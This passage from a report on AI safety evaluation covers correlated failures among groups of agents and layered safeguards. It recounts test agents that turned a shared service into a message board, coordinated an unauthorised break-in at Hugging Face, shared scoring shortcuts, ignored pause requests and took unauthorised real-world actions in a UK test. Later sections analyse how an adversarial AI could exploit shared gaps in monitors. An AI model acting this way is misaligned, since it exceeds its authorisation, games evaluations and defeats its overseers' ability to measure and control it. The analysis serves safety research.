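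Testers could find many of these problems by placing one agent in a simulated group. In an Anthropic experiment on trust that did this, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice when one source contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A similar test could show whether a reviewer approves a colleague's harmful design, or whether an agent speaks up when only it knows an important fact.

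Scripted partners take few resources to run and make results easy to compare, but they work best when the tester knows what the other agents are likely to do. In the conflict over programming languages, each agent's sabotage was a response to what the others had just done. A script would not escalate in the same way, just as recorded market data could not respond to the selling program of 2010. Testers could use scripts to check for known weaknesses and run groups of real agents to find new ones.

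Mixed groups might behave differently from groups of copies. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions and will not all run on Claude. None of these experiments tests such varied groups well. Shen and colleagues and Bajaj and colleagues used one model per group, and the agents on each chat server in *Agents of Chaos* all ran on the same model. Mixing models should make identical choices less common, although models from different companies still share many errors. Mixing might not prevent the conflict over programming languages, which began with incompatible instructions.

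Laboratory groups may also behave differently from real ones. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted, so their results do not show how often an ordinary AI team would behave badly. A real consultancy would probably have a person read the proposal before sending it to a client. But real groups can run for months, while the conflict experiment lasted four hours, and real users may give agents wider access than researchers would allow. The laboratory results are therefore more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting how often it will happen.

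## What happens when test runs assumed to be isolated affect one another?

In the experiments on groups of agents, researchers put the agents together on purpose. Most evaluations instead run a model many times and treat each run as a separate observation. In July 2026, agents in two such evaluations found ways to contact each other. One evaluation was at OpenAI and the other at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

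### What a reported score assumes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The score estimates how well the model would do on the whole set, and the standard error measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are independent draws, the standard error is

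√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 75% on 2,500 questions, this is about 0.87 percentage points.

MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are only 250 problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. When Miller tested Anthropic models, the standard error was 0.86 points if he treated all the questions as independent and 1.62 points if he grouped translations of the same problem.

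The larger error means that the 2,500 questions carry as much information as about 700 independent ones. Ten versions of a problem are therefore equivalent to about 2.8 independent questions, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28 under the formula for the effective number. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

Repeating a question makes a score less precise than adding a new question would. If the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking every question ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the score by 60%. An analyst who counted the ten answers as ten separate questions would expect a 90% reduction and report a standard error half its true size. This error matters when models have similar scores because, as *evalci* (2026) notes, two tests of the same model can differ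 by more than the published gap between two models.

Miller's correction widens the error bars but leaves the score unchanged. It also requires the analyst to know which questions belong together, and it assumes the groups are independent. Contact between runs can violate that assumption and also change the score.

### Separate runs that shared a service

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs. From 7 July 2026, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But the containers could all reach the same internal service for downloading software, because agents sometimes had to install it.

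METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reconstructs what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its members and one member of Redwood Research. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in the shared service and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

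About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score their work. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Runs had already been in contact before this. On 12 May, an agent in a training run used the service to ask other agents for a missing file, and others soon left notes too. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

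After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed a login that many runs shared and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the contact between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the runs still shared the service.

Runs could affect each other even when they took place at different times. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found files that earlier agents had left in the service and used them to regain administrator access. Starting a fresh container for every run does not make the runs independent if something outside the containers keeps a record of what earlier agents did.

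### What the agents could do only together

The agents shared discoveries, login details, software tools and offers of help. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger compute budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the newcomer.

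The board also let agents learn things that an agent working alone could not. A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so a lone agent cannot see what happens next and try again. Some agents on the board risked failing their own tasks to give the others this information. METR judges that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's results by itself.

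Agents also influenced each other's decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that it had no authority to do so and paused. Another agent, which had no authority either, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

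The agents sometimes overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. The agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, so OpenAI concluded that the attack did not improve their scores.

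### What the score then measures

ExploitGym is supposed to measure what a model can do alone on each task. But within hours of the board being created, its users had worked out a shortcut that gave the answer to any task. An agent that submitted such an answer would have passed without showing the skill the task was meant to test. METR did not investigate in detail what the agents finally submitted, so its report does not show how many passes came from shared work.

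Sharing between runs could greatly distort a score. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks without shortcuts, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a shortcut that solves every task. If the runs are isolated, shortcuts barely affect the score. If the agents can communicate and one discovery lets all of them pass, the score rises to 100%.

| Runs launched together | Chance that at least one finds the shortcut | Average score, isolated runs | Average score, communicating runs |
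|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 60% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 60% | 63.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 60% | 85.3% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 60% | 98% |

The communicating runs' score depends on how many runs the evaluator launches, even though the model is the same in every row. With 1,000 runs, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 1.5 points if no run found the shortcut, but the true standard deviation is nearly 12 points because the result is either about 60% or 100%. Miller's correction cannot fix this, because all the runs belong to one group. The evaluator would have to repeat the whole evaluation in several unconnected environments.

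Contact between runs can also lower a score. Some of OpenAI's agents crashed or ended their own runs during experiments for the group, and others stopped working on their assigned tasks. An evaluator therefore can't correct for communication by subtracting a fixed amount.

The distortion would probably be greatest on the hardest tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Hard tasks are also the most useful for telling strong models apart.

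OpenAI meant to use the evaluation to help choose safeguards, and the evaluation would have scored each run separately. But the agents broke into another company by combining discoveries from different runs, so even an accurate score for isolated agents would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

### Messages between runs in the UK test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agents had open access to the internet, so they could contact each other through public websites. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

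One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other materials, along with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

If the 10 runs were independent, the estimated rate of misbehavior would be 8.2%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. But AISI reports that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. If later agents misbehaved partly because they found what that agent had left, 8.2% would overstate how often an isolated agent misbehaves. The rate for a group of agents that can communicate could be higher or lower, and one such group is not enough to estimate it.

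The conditions encouraged risky behaviour. AISI had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. These errors don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, and it is uncertain when, or to what extent, the agents understood that their actions were real.

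### Can many copies turn bad at once?

Will Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that many copies of a model could become dangerous together even if none of them secretly pursues the same harmful goal in every situation. Many accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve a model with such a goal.

He starts from the fact that a model can behave well in most situations and badly in a particular one. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably do the same to others. Copies that share an environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, can all encounter that situation at about the same time. The misbehaviour might spread through messages between agents, or it might have a shared cause elsewhere in the environment.

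Therefore, neither evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal nor a clean record in separate tests would rule out a sudden change in many copies. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of misbehaving in similar conditions is below about 0.1% per run. But as in the earlier example of 1,000 copies, a low rate for each copy does not limit how many fail at once if they share a trigger.

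The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. The agents were trying to pass their tests and discussed this openly in their written reasoning. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% joined it, most of them quickly. They joined even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

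But these agents were not a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Messages from others may therefore have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. The 1,200 agents on the board were also at most about 6% of those launched. A better test of Anderson's argument would show such a board to agents with solvable tasks and count how many joined.

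Anderson cites other evidence against a strong version of his claim. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce, although Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. The agents in the OpenAI incident also pursued only the modest goal of passing their evaluation. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate correlated failures, even though he considers them less dangerous than deliberate coordination by agents with a hidden goal.

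Anderson also wrote that he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the group, but OpenAI published some the same day. According to its account, several agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Copies of a model can therefore respond differently to the same board, probably because they have different tasks and histories. This weakens the assumption that one trigger would affect every copy, but in this case there were too few objectors to stop the attack.

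Training may explain why so many agents cooperated. OpenAI trains models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes they extended this habit to channels it had not authorised. Anderson would find this less worrying than if agents had learned to seek allies as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. The UK test shows that contact between runs also occurs with models other than OpenAI's, but Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, so the test does not establish which explanation is right.

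### Unusual conditions and incomplete records

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into as intended. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents allowed more computation for reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

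The evaluation also lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, the instructions and software from those products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so their success on records of the incident may not carry over to a different one.

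These conditions make the attack a poor basis for estimating how often agents in ordinary use would do something similar. They are a weaker reason to dismiss contact between runs, because the agent that asked for a missing file in May was working on an ordinary training task, and the agents in the UK test used a different channel and mostly a model from a different developer.

The independent investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7–13 July, so they did not examine the earlier contact during training or the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

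The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They checked its work where they could, but it made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The records covered only agents that had used the board, so the investigators could not use them to learn how those agents differed from the tens of thousands that never found it.

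## How much protection do several safeguards give if they can fail together?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model that could have shared a fault with the agents it was checking. Developers who practise defence in depth face this problem whenever they add a safeguard, because a new layer helps only if it works when the others fail.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A developer with a single safeguard would have to cut its failure rate a hundredfold to match that. Combining safeguards is appealing mostly because three mediocre ones are usually much easier to build than one excellent one.

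### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers correct this arithmetic with the beta-factor model. It divides each safeguard's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all *n* fail is approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

Suppose each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time (*Q* = 10%), and a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause then occurs 1% of the time, and each safeguard fails independently another 9% of the time. All three fail together 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.07% of the time, more than ten times the 0.1% rate for fully independent safeguards.

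| Number of safeguards | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 1% | All fail if β = 10% | All fail if β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 3.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.10% | 1.00% | 3.00% |

When β is 10%, adding more layers cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below 1%, because the shared cause defeats every layer. Halving the independent failures of all three existing safeguards would lower that chance only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving β would lower it to 0.59%.

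An unreliable safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a reliable one if its failures are unrelated to those of the existing safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers the risk from 1.07% to 1.01%, while adding one that fails independently 30% of the time lowers it to 0.32%.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only two of three safeguards. It also assumes that safeguards don't interfere with each other. The trading halts of August 2015 probably interfered with each other by making related securities harder to price.

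### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the plant needed electricity to cool its fuel. The emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). A test of whether each generator could start after a loss of outside power would have found nothing wrong.

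A tsunami reached the plant about 40 minutes later. Engineers had designed the defences for waves of up to 5.7 metres, but these were over 14 metres high, according to IAEA (2011), an International Atomic Energy Agency expert mission report. The water knocked out every power source except one generator, and three reactors suffered severe core damage.

The plant also had batteries, which work on a different principle from diesel generators, but the same water flooded those at Units 1 and 2. The batteries at Unit 3 stayed dry but ran down after about 30 hours because the flood had ruined their charger. The one surviving generator, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and stood above the flood level, and operators used it to supply Units 5 and 6. The IAEA mission's recommendations included diversity as well as spare equipment and physical separation.

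At the neighbouring Fukushima Dai-ni plant, the tsunami also exceeded the design height, but one outside power line still worked. Workers laid more than 9 kilometres of temporary cable in 16 hours, and operators brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown.

Fukushima also shows a weakness in using a single value of β. Generators on one site may seldom break down together in ordinary years, yet nearly all of them can fail once water passes a certain height. A β averaged over ordinary years would underestimate the risk of losing them together in such a flood.

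### How regulators estimate the shared fraction

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates shared failures from the records of working plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* (CCF stands for "common-cause failure") describes searches of plants' event and equipment reports for failures that contribute to common-cause events. Analysts then count the failure events that disabled exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on. They divide each count by the total to get fractions called alpha factors. Unlike the beta-factor model, these account for events that disable several components but not the whole group.

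Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that 1.07% of failure-to-start events in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both. Out of 1,000 such events, about 11 would disable both pumps and 989 would disable one. Each pump would then fail in about 505 events, the 11 plus half of the 989, so about 2% of its failures would be shared. The 1.07% figure, called the alpha factor, rises to 3.5% for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, and to 1.9% for human error.

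These estimates get harder to make as plants improve, because there are fewer events to base them on. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Analysts update the estimates every five years with the latest 15 years of data. They start from an average for many components and adjust it for each component using its own records.

Sometimes there is almost no data with which to adjust the starting average. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found only five plants with two or more turbine-driven pumps in one type of backup cooling system. Fifteen years of records for these pumps contained no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure of each type, so the final estimate stayed close to the starting average. Its accuracy therefore depends on the assumption that these pumps resemble other equipment.

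AI developers don't have decades of comparable records, and their safeguards change much faster than pumps do, so a value of β for AI safeguards would be mostly a guess.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Without failure records, one can still ask whether the same circumstances would defeat several safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine-learning researcher Florian Mai do this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people intend:

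- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model rates the answers, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor and, if all goes well, outperforms it.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
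- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own.

The table gives their verdicts on which techniques each condition could defeat.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
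| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | |
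| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share many weaknesses. Human feedback has five weak points in the table, and the other two techniques have the same five, so a developer who used all three would still be weak in all five places. This overlap is unsurprising because all three techniques rely on a judge's feedback and pass it to the model through similar training. AI feedback adds even less protection because different models share some of the same errors.

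Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses, with only the last condition in the table common to both. A model that was only pretending to share people's aims might fool representation engineering, but a successful debate could expose it. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge or on AI systems that could collude. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two, although they knew of no highly capable general system that had been trained with debate.

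The techniques that would add the most variety are the hardest to add to an existing system. Scientist AI has the fewest weak points, but it would need new training methods and would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument and judgement, and they measured no failure rates. Some of the paper's verdicts are also inconsistent. Its table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but its text describes both as risks, so the technique has either two weak points or four. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which developers use alongside training and which might fail in different circumstances.

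Even if the table's verdicts were correct, they wouldn't show how large the risk is, because a condition counts as a weak point if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose three techniques share one weak point and each fails 10% of the time overall. If the condition always holds and the techniques fail independently under it, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If the condition holds 20% of the time and each technique then independently has a 50% chance of failing, all three fail together 2.5% of the time. If it holds 10% of the time and always defeats all three, they fail together 10% of the time. The table would look the same in each case, so it can't supply a value of β, though it is useful for choosing which techniques to study together.

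### An adversary that looks for the gap

Some critics object that correlation figures mean little for powerful AI systems. A system that intended harm could wait for a situation in which every safeguard fails, or bring it about, even if that situation would almost never arise by chance. Dung and Mai's analysis does consider hostile systems, since their list includes deception and collusion. But it considers one condition at a time, while an adversary could combine several.

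Defenders of layered safeguards reply that the adversary would not know all the defences and could not probe them without risking an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what a system can do, making it less able to attack the others.

A simple model helps to test both positions. Suppose an adversary chooses attacks blindly. Each attack gets past every safeguard with probability *p*, and each failed attack has a probability *d* of exposing the adversary and ending its attempts. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

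*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table uses the earlier figures for three safeguards, 0.1% if they are independent and 1.07% if a tenth of their failures are shared.

| Chance that a failed attack exposes the adversary | It succeeds, independent safeguards | It succeeds, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 92% |

Correlation still matters a great deal when an adversary has to guess, which counts against the general objection. But the safeguards protect well only if failed attacks usually raise an alarm, and the alarm could fail for the same reasons as the other layers. The model also overestimates protection, because a real adversary would learn from its failures and choose better attacks.

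If the adversary already knows an attack that every safeguard misses, it succeeds the first time in every row, and the objection is right that average failure rates don't measure this risk. Overlap still matters, because the adversary needs a gap that all the layers share. Making shared gaps rare is enough to protect against accidents, but a developer facing an informed adversary has to find and close them.

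The July 2026 incident at OpenAI offers some evidence about how much such a system would know, although the agents involved were trying to pass a test, not to defeat their developer. They did lack knowledge of the defences, since they were wrong about what the scoring program checked, but this mistake was part of what led them to attack Hugging Face. When copies share what they learn, as those agents did, stopping one of them does not erase its discoveries, which has much the same effect as lowering *d*.

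The defenders' reply is therefore most convincing for a single system that gets few attempts and cannot contact other copies. It is weaker for thousands of copies that can communicate, or for models that have read published descriptions of their own safeguards.

### An imperfect AI as a second check

Testing safeguards separately can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a benchmark that tests whether AI models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories. Its creators concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a laboratory would use the AI alongside a person, who also misses hazards, and that harm would require both to miss the same one.

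| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Missed by the person alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 50% | 15% |

These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Radpour expects the person and the model to make different errors because a model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to risky habits. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less convincing for unusual hazards that neither the person nor the model has learned about. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the model misses 30%, the pair could miss anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

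A more direct way to calculate the result is to multiply the AI's miss rate by the share of those missed hazards that the person also misses. If that share is 20%, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all hazards. The pair does worse than the person alone, who misses 20% of all hazards, only if the person misses more than two-thirds of the hazards the AI missed. That could happen if people stopped looking whenever the AI raised no concern. Radpour calls correlated errors caused by over-reliance the most dangerous case.

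The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If the person ignored half of them, the pair would miss 13% of hazards instead of 6%. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance compared with missed hazards, but people could learn to ignore a tool that raises too many.

Results for people and AI working together are better evidence than the product of their separate miss rates. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This supports the claim that an imperfect AI can be a useful second check, but it doesn't show how well people would use one in a laboratory.

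Two safeguards together can miss fewer flaws than they would if their errors were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty to two different checks. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between those rates, which is positive if both tend to miss the same kinds of flaw and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all hazards are chemical and half are electrical. A person misses 10% of the chemical hazards and 30% of the electrical ones, for an average of 20%. An AI misses 50% of the chemical hazards and 10% of the electrical ones, for an average of 30%. Together they miss 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 4%, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. If the AI's two miss rates were swapped, they would together miss 8%.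 The AI's own accuracy would be 70% in both cases, so measuring it alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a pair of checks rather than of either one, so a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of the AI. Ghanem also concludes that separate organisations can still make the same errors. A widely used standard for verifying software requires the reviewers to have different technical staff, management and funding from the developers, but two companies could meet all three requirements and still rely on the same AI model.

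Tools that apply fixed rules, such as programs that scan code for known types of flaw, can restore independence for the faults they cover. None of them would catch a mistake in the specification, because every check of the software against that specification would pass the same wrong result.

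## When is it safe enough to study the parts separately, and how can one check?

One reason to test parts separately is that there are too many combinations to test them all. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10²⁰ possible combinations of settings, so a computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try them all. Every safety assessment therefore leaves out some interactions, and assessors have to choose which ones.

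Testing parts separately also helps to locate faults. When a group of agents fails, investigators must work out which step was responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step. Testing one agent largely avoids these problems. It can also improve the group, because later agents often fail to correct early mistakes. The same report cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure.

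A wrong model of the interactions can be worse than none. If an analyst tests all 190 pairs of twenty components for correlation at the usual 5% threshold, about nine or ten pairs will appear related by chance even if all the components are independent. The analyst may then pay to separate parts that never affected each other. Assuming the wrong mechanism can do more harm. For example, cutting demand relieves overloaded power lines but can worsen a cascade of rising voltage. An analyst who knows that a model omits interactions can at least leave a safety margin for them.

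### Weak links matter more over time

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) shows when an analyst may ignore weak links. It studies nearly decomposable systems, in which parts affect each other strongly within a group but only weakly across groups. Over short periods, each group behaves almost as if it were alone. Over long periods, the weak links determine how the groups change, but each group responds only to the overall state of the others, not to their internal details.

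Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Walls that insulate fairly well separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every half-hour, while the difference between two rooms halves every two days. One room starts at an average of 25°C and the other at 15°C.

| Time elapsed | Differences left within each room | Actual room averages | Error from treating rooms as sealed |
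|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 24.8°C and 15.2°C | 0.2°C |
| 2 days | almost none | 22.5°C and 17.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1 week | almost none | 20.4°C and 19.6°C | 4.6°C |

Whether a link between parts is weak enough to ignore depends on how long the system runs. An engineer who treated the rooms as sealed would be nearly right after three hours and badly wrong after a week, even though the link between them never got stronger. Similarly, a tiny coupling error in a decision model can remove half the value over a long enough horizon. Separate tests are therefore a better guide to agents that finish a short task and shut down than to agents that keep memories for months.

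Researchers have paid little attention to how systems behave over long periods. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system remains acceptable over time, compared with 105 about its behaviour more generally.

Near-decomposability also makes monitoring easier. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building will change. A company might similarly monitor groups of agents through a few totals, such as money spent or computation used, without following every message.

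This reasoning assumes that the strength of the links is fixed and that effects are proportional to their causes. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can grow into large ones in non-linear systems, which makes it hard to separate one group's influence from another's. Agents can also strengthen their own links. The software-download service that OpenAI's test runs shared in July 2026 looked like a weak link until agents turned it into a message board. Measuring contact between the runs before then would not have predicted what followed.

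### How many conditions does a failure need?

Even when parts interact strongly, testers may not need to try every combination. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their collaborators counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger known software failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of settings would find this fault, which testing each setting separately could miss.

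In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues then examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule".

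The rule could make thorough testing practical. Each test of the device sets all 20 inputs at once, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 4,845 groups of four inputs. Each group has 10⁴ possible combinations, so covering all of them takes at least 10,000 tests. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests may be needed in practice, which is a manageable number if a computer runs them. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool can do it with 180.

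The evidence for the rule has gaps. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices came with enough information to count the conditions each failure needed. A failure that needs ten conditions at once is less likely to occur and be reported, so failure records may make complex interactions look rarer than they are. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events.

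Agents' behavior depends heavily on such sequences, because a message can contain any text and each response depends on the conversation so far. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed group runs and found that many failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Most were failures to correct errors or to reach a sound joint decision, rather than isolated mistakes in the first round. A list of starting conditions would not fully describe how such failures develop. Agents may also search for unusual combinations when ordinary methods fail, so it is less reassuring that a combination rarely occurs by chance.

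A failure can involve many agents but require only a few conditions. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but much of what made it possible was a shared service, tasks that looked impossible and unusually persistent models. The interaction rule may therefore help testers choose set-ups for groups of agents, although it gives no guarantee.

Suppose a tester chooses ten conditions that can be on or off, such as a private channel, shared memory, a deadline and an impossible task. There are 1,024 possible set-ups, but 12 well-chosen ones include every on/off combination of any three conditions. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, the tester must also repeat each set-up. If a failure occurs in 5% of a set-up's runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so the whole test would take 708 runs.

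### Shared dependencies and joint failures

Listing what the parts have in common takes little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking which agents share an underlying model, training data or style of prompt. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that the list should also include download services, login accounts and stored files.

The list should also cover permissions that are dangerous in combination. Spera shows that analysts can work out the smallest dangerous sets of capabilities in advance, which makes each proposed group quick to check. For example, a company might forbid any group that can both read medical records and send email outside the company.

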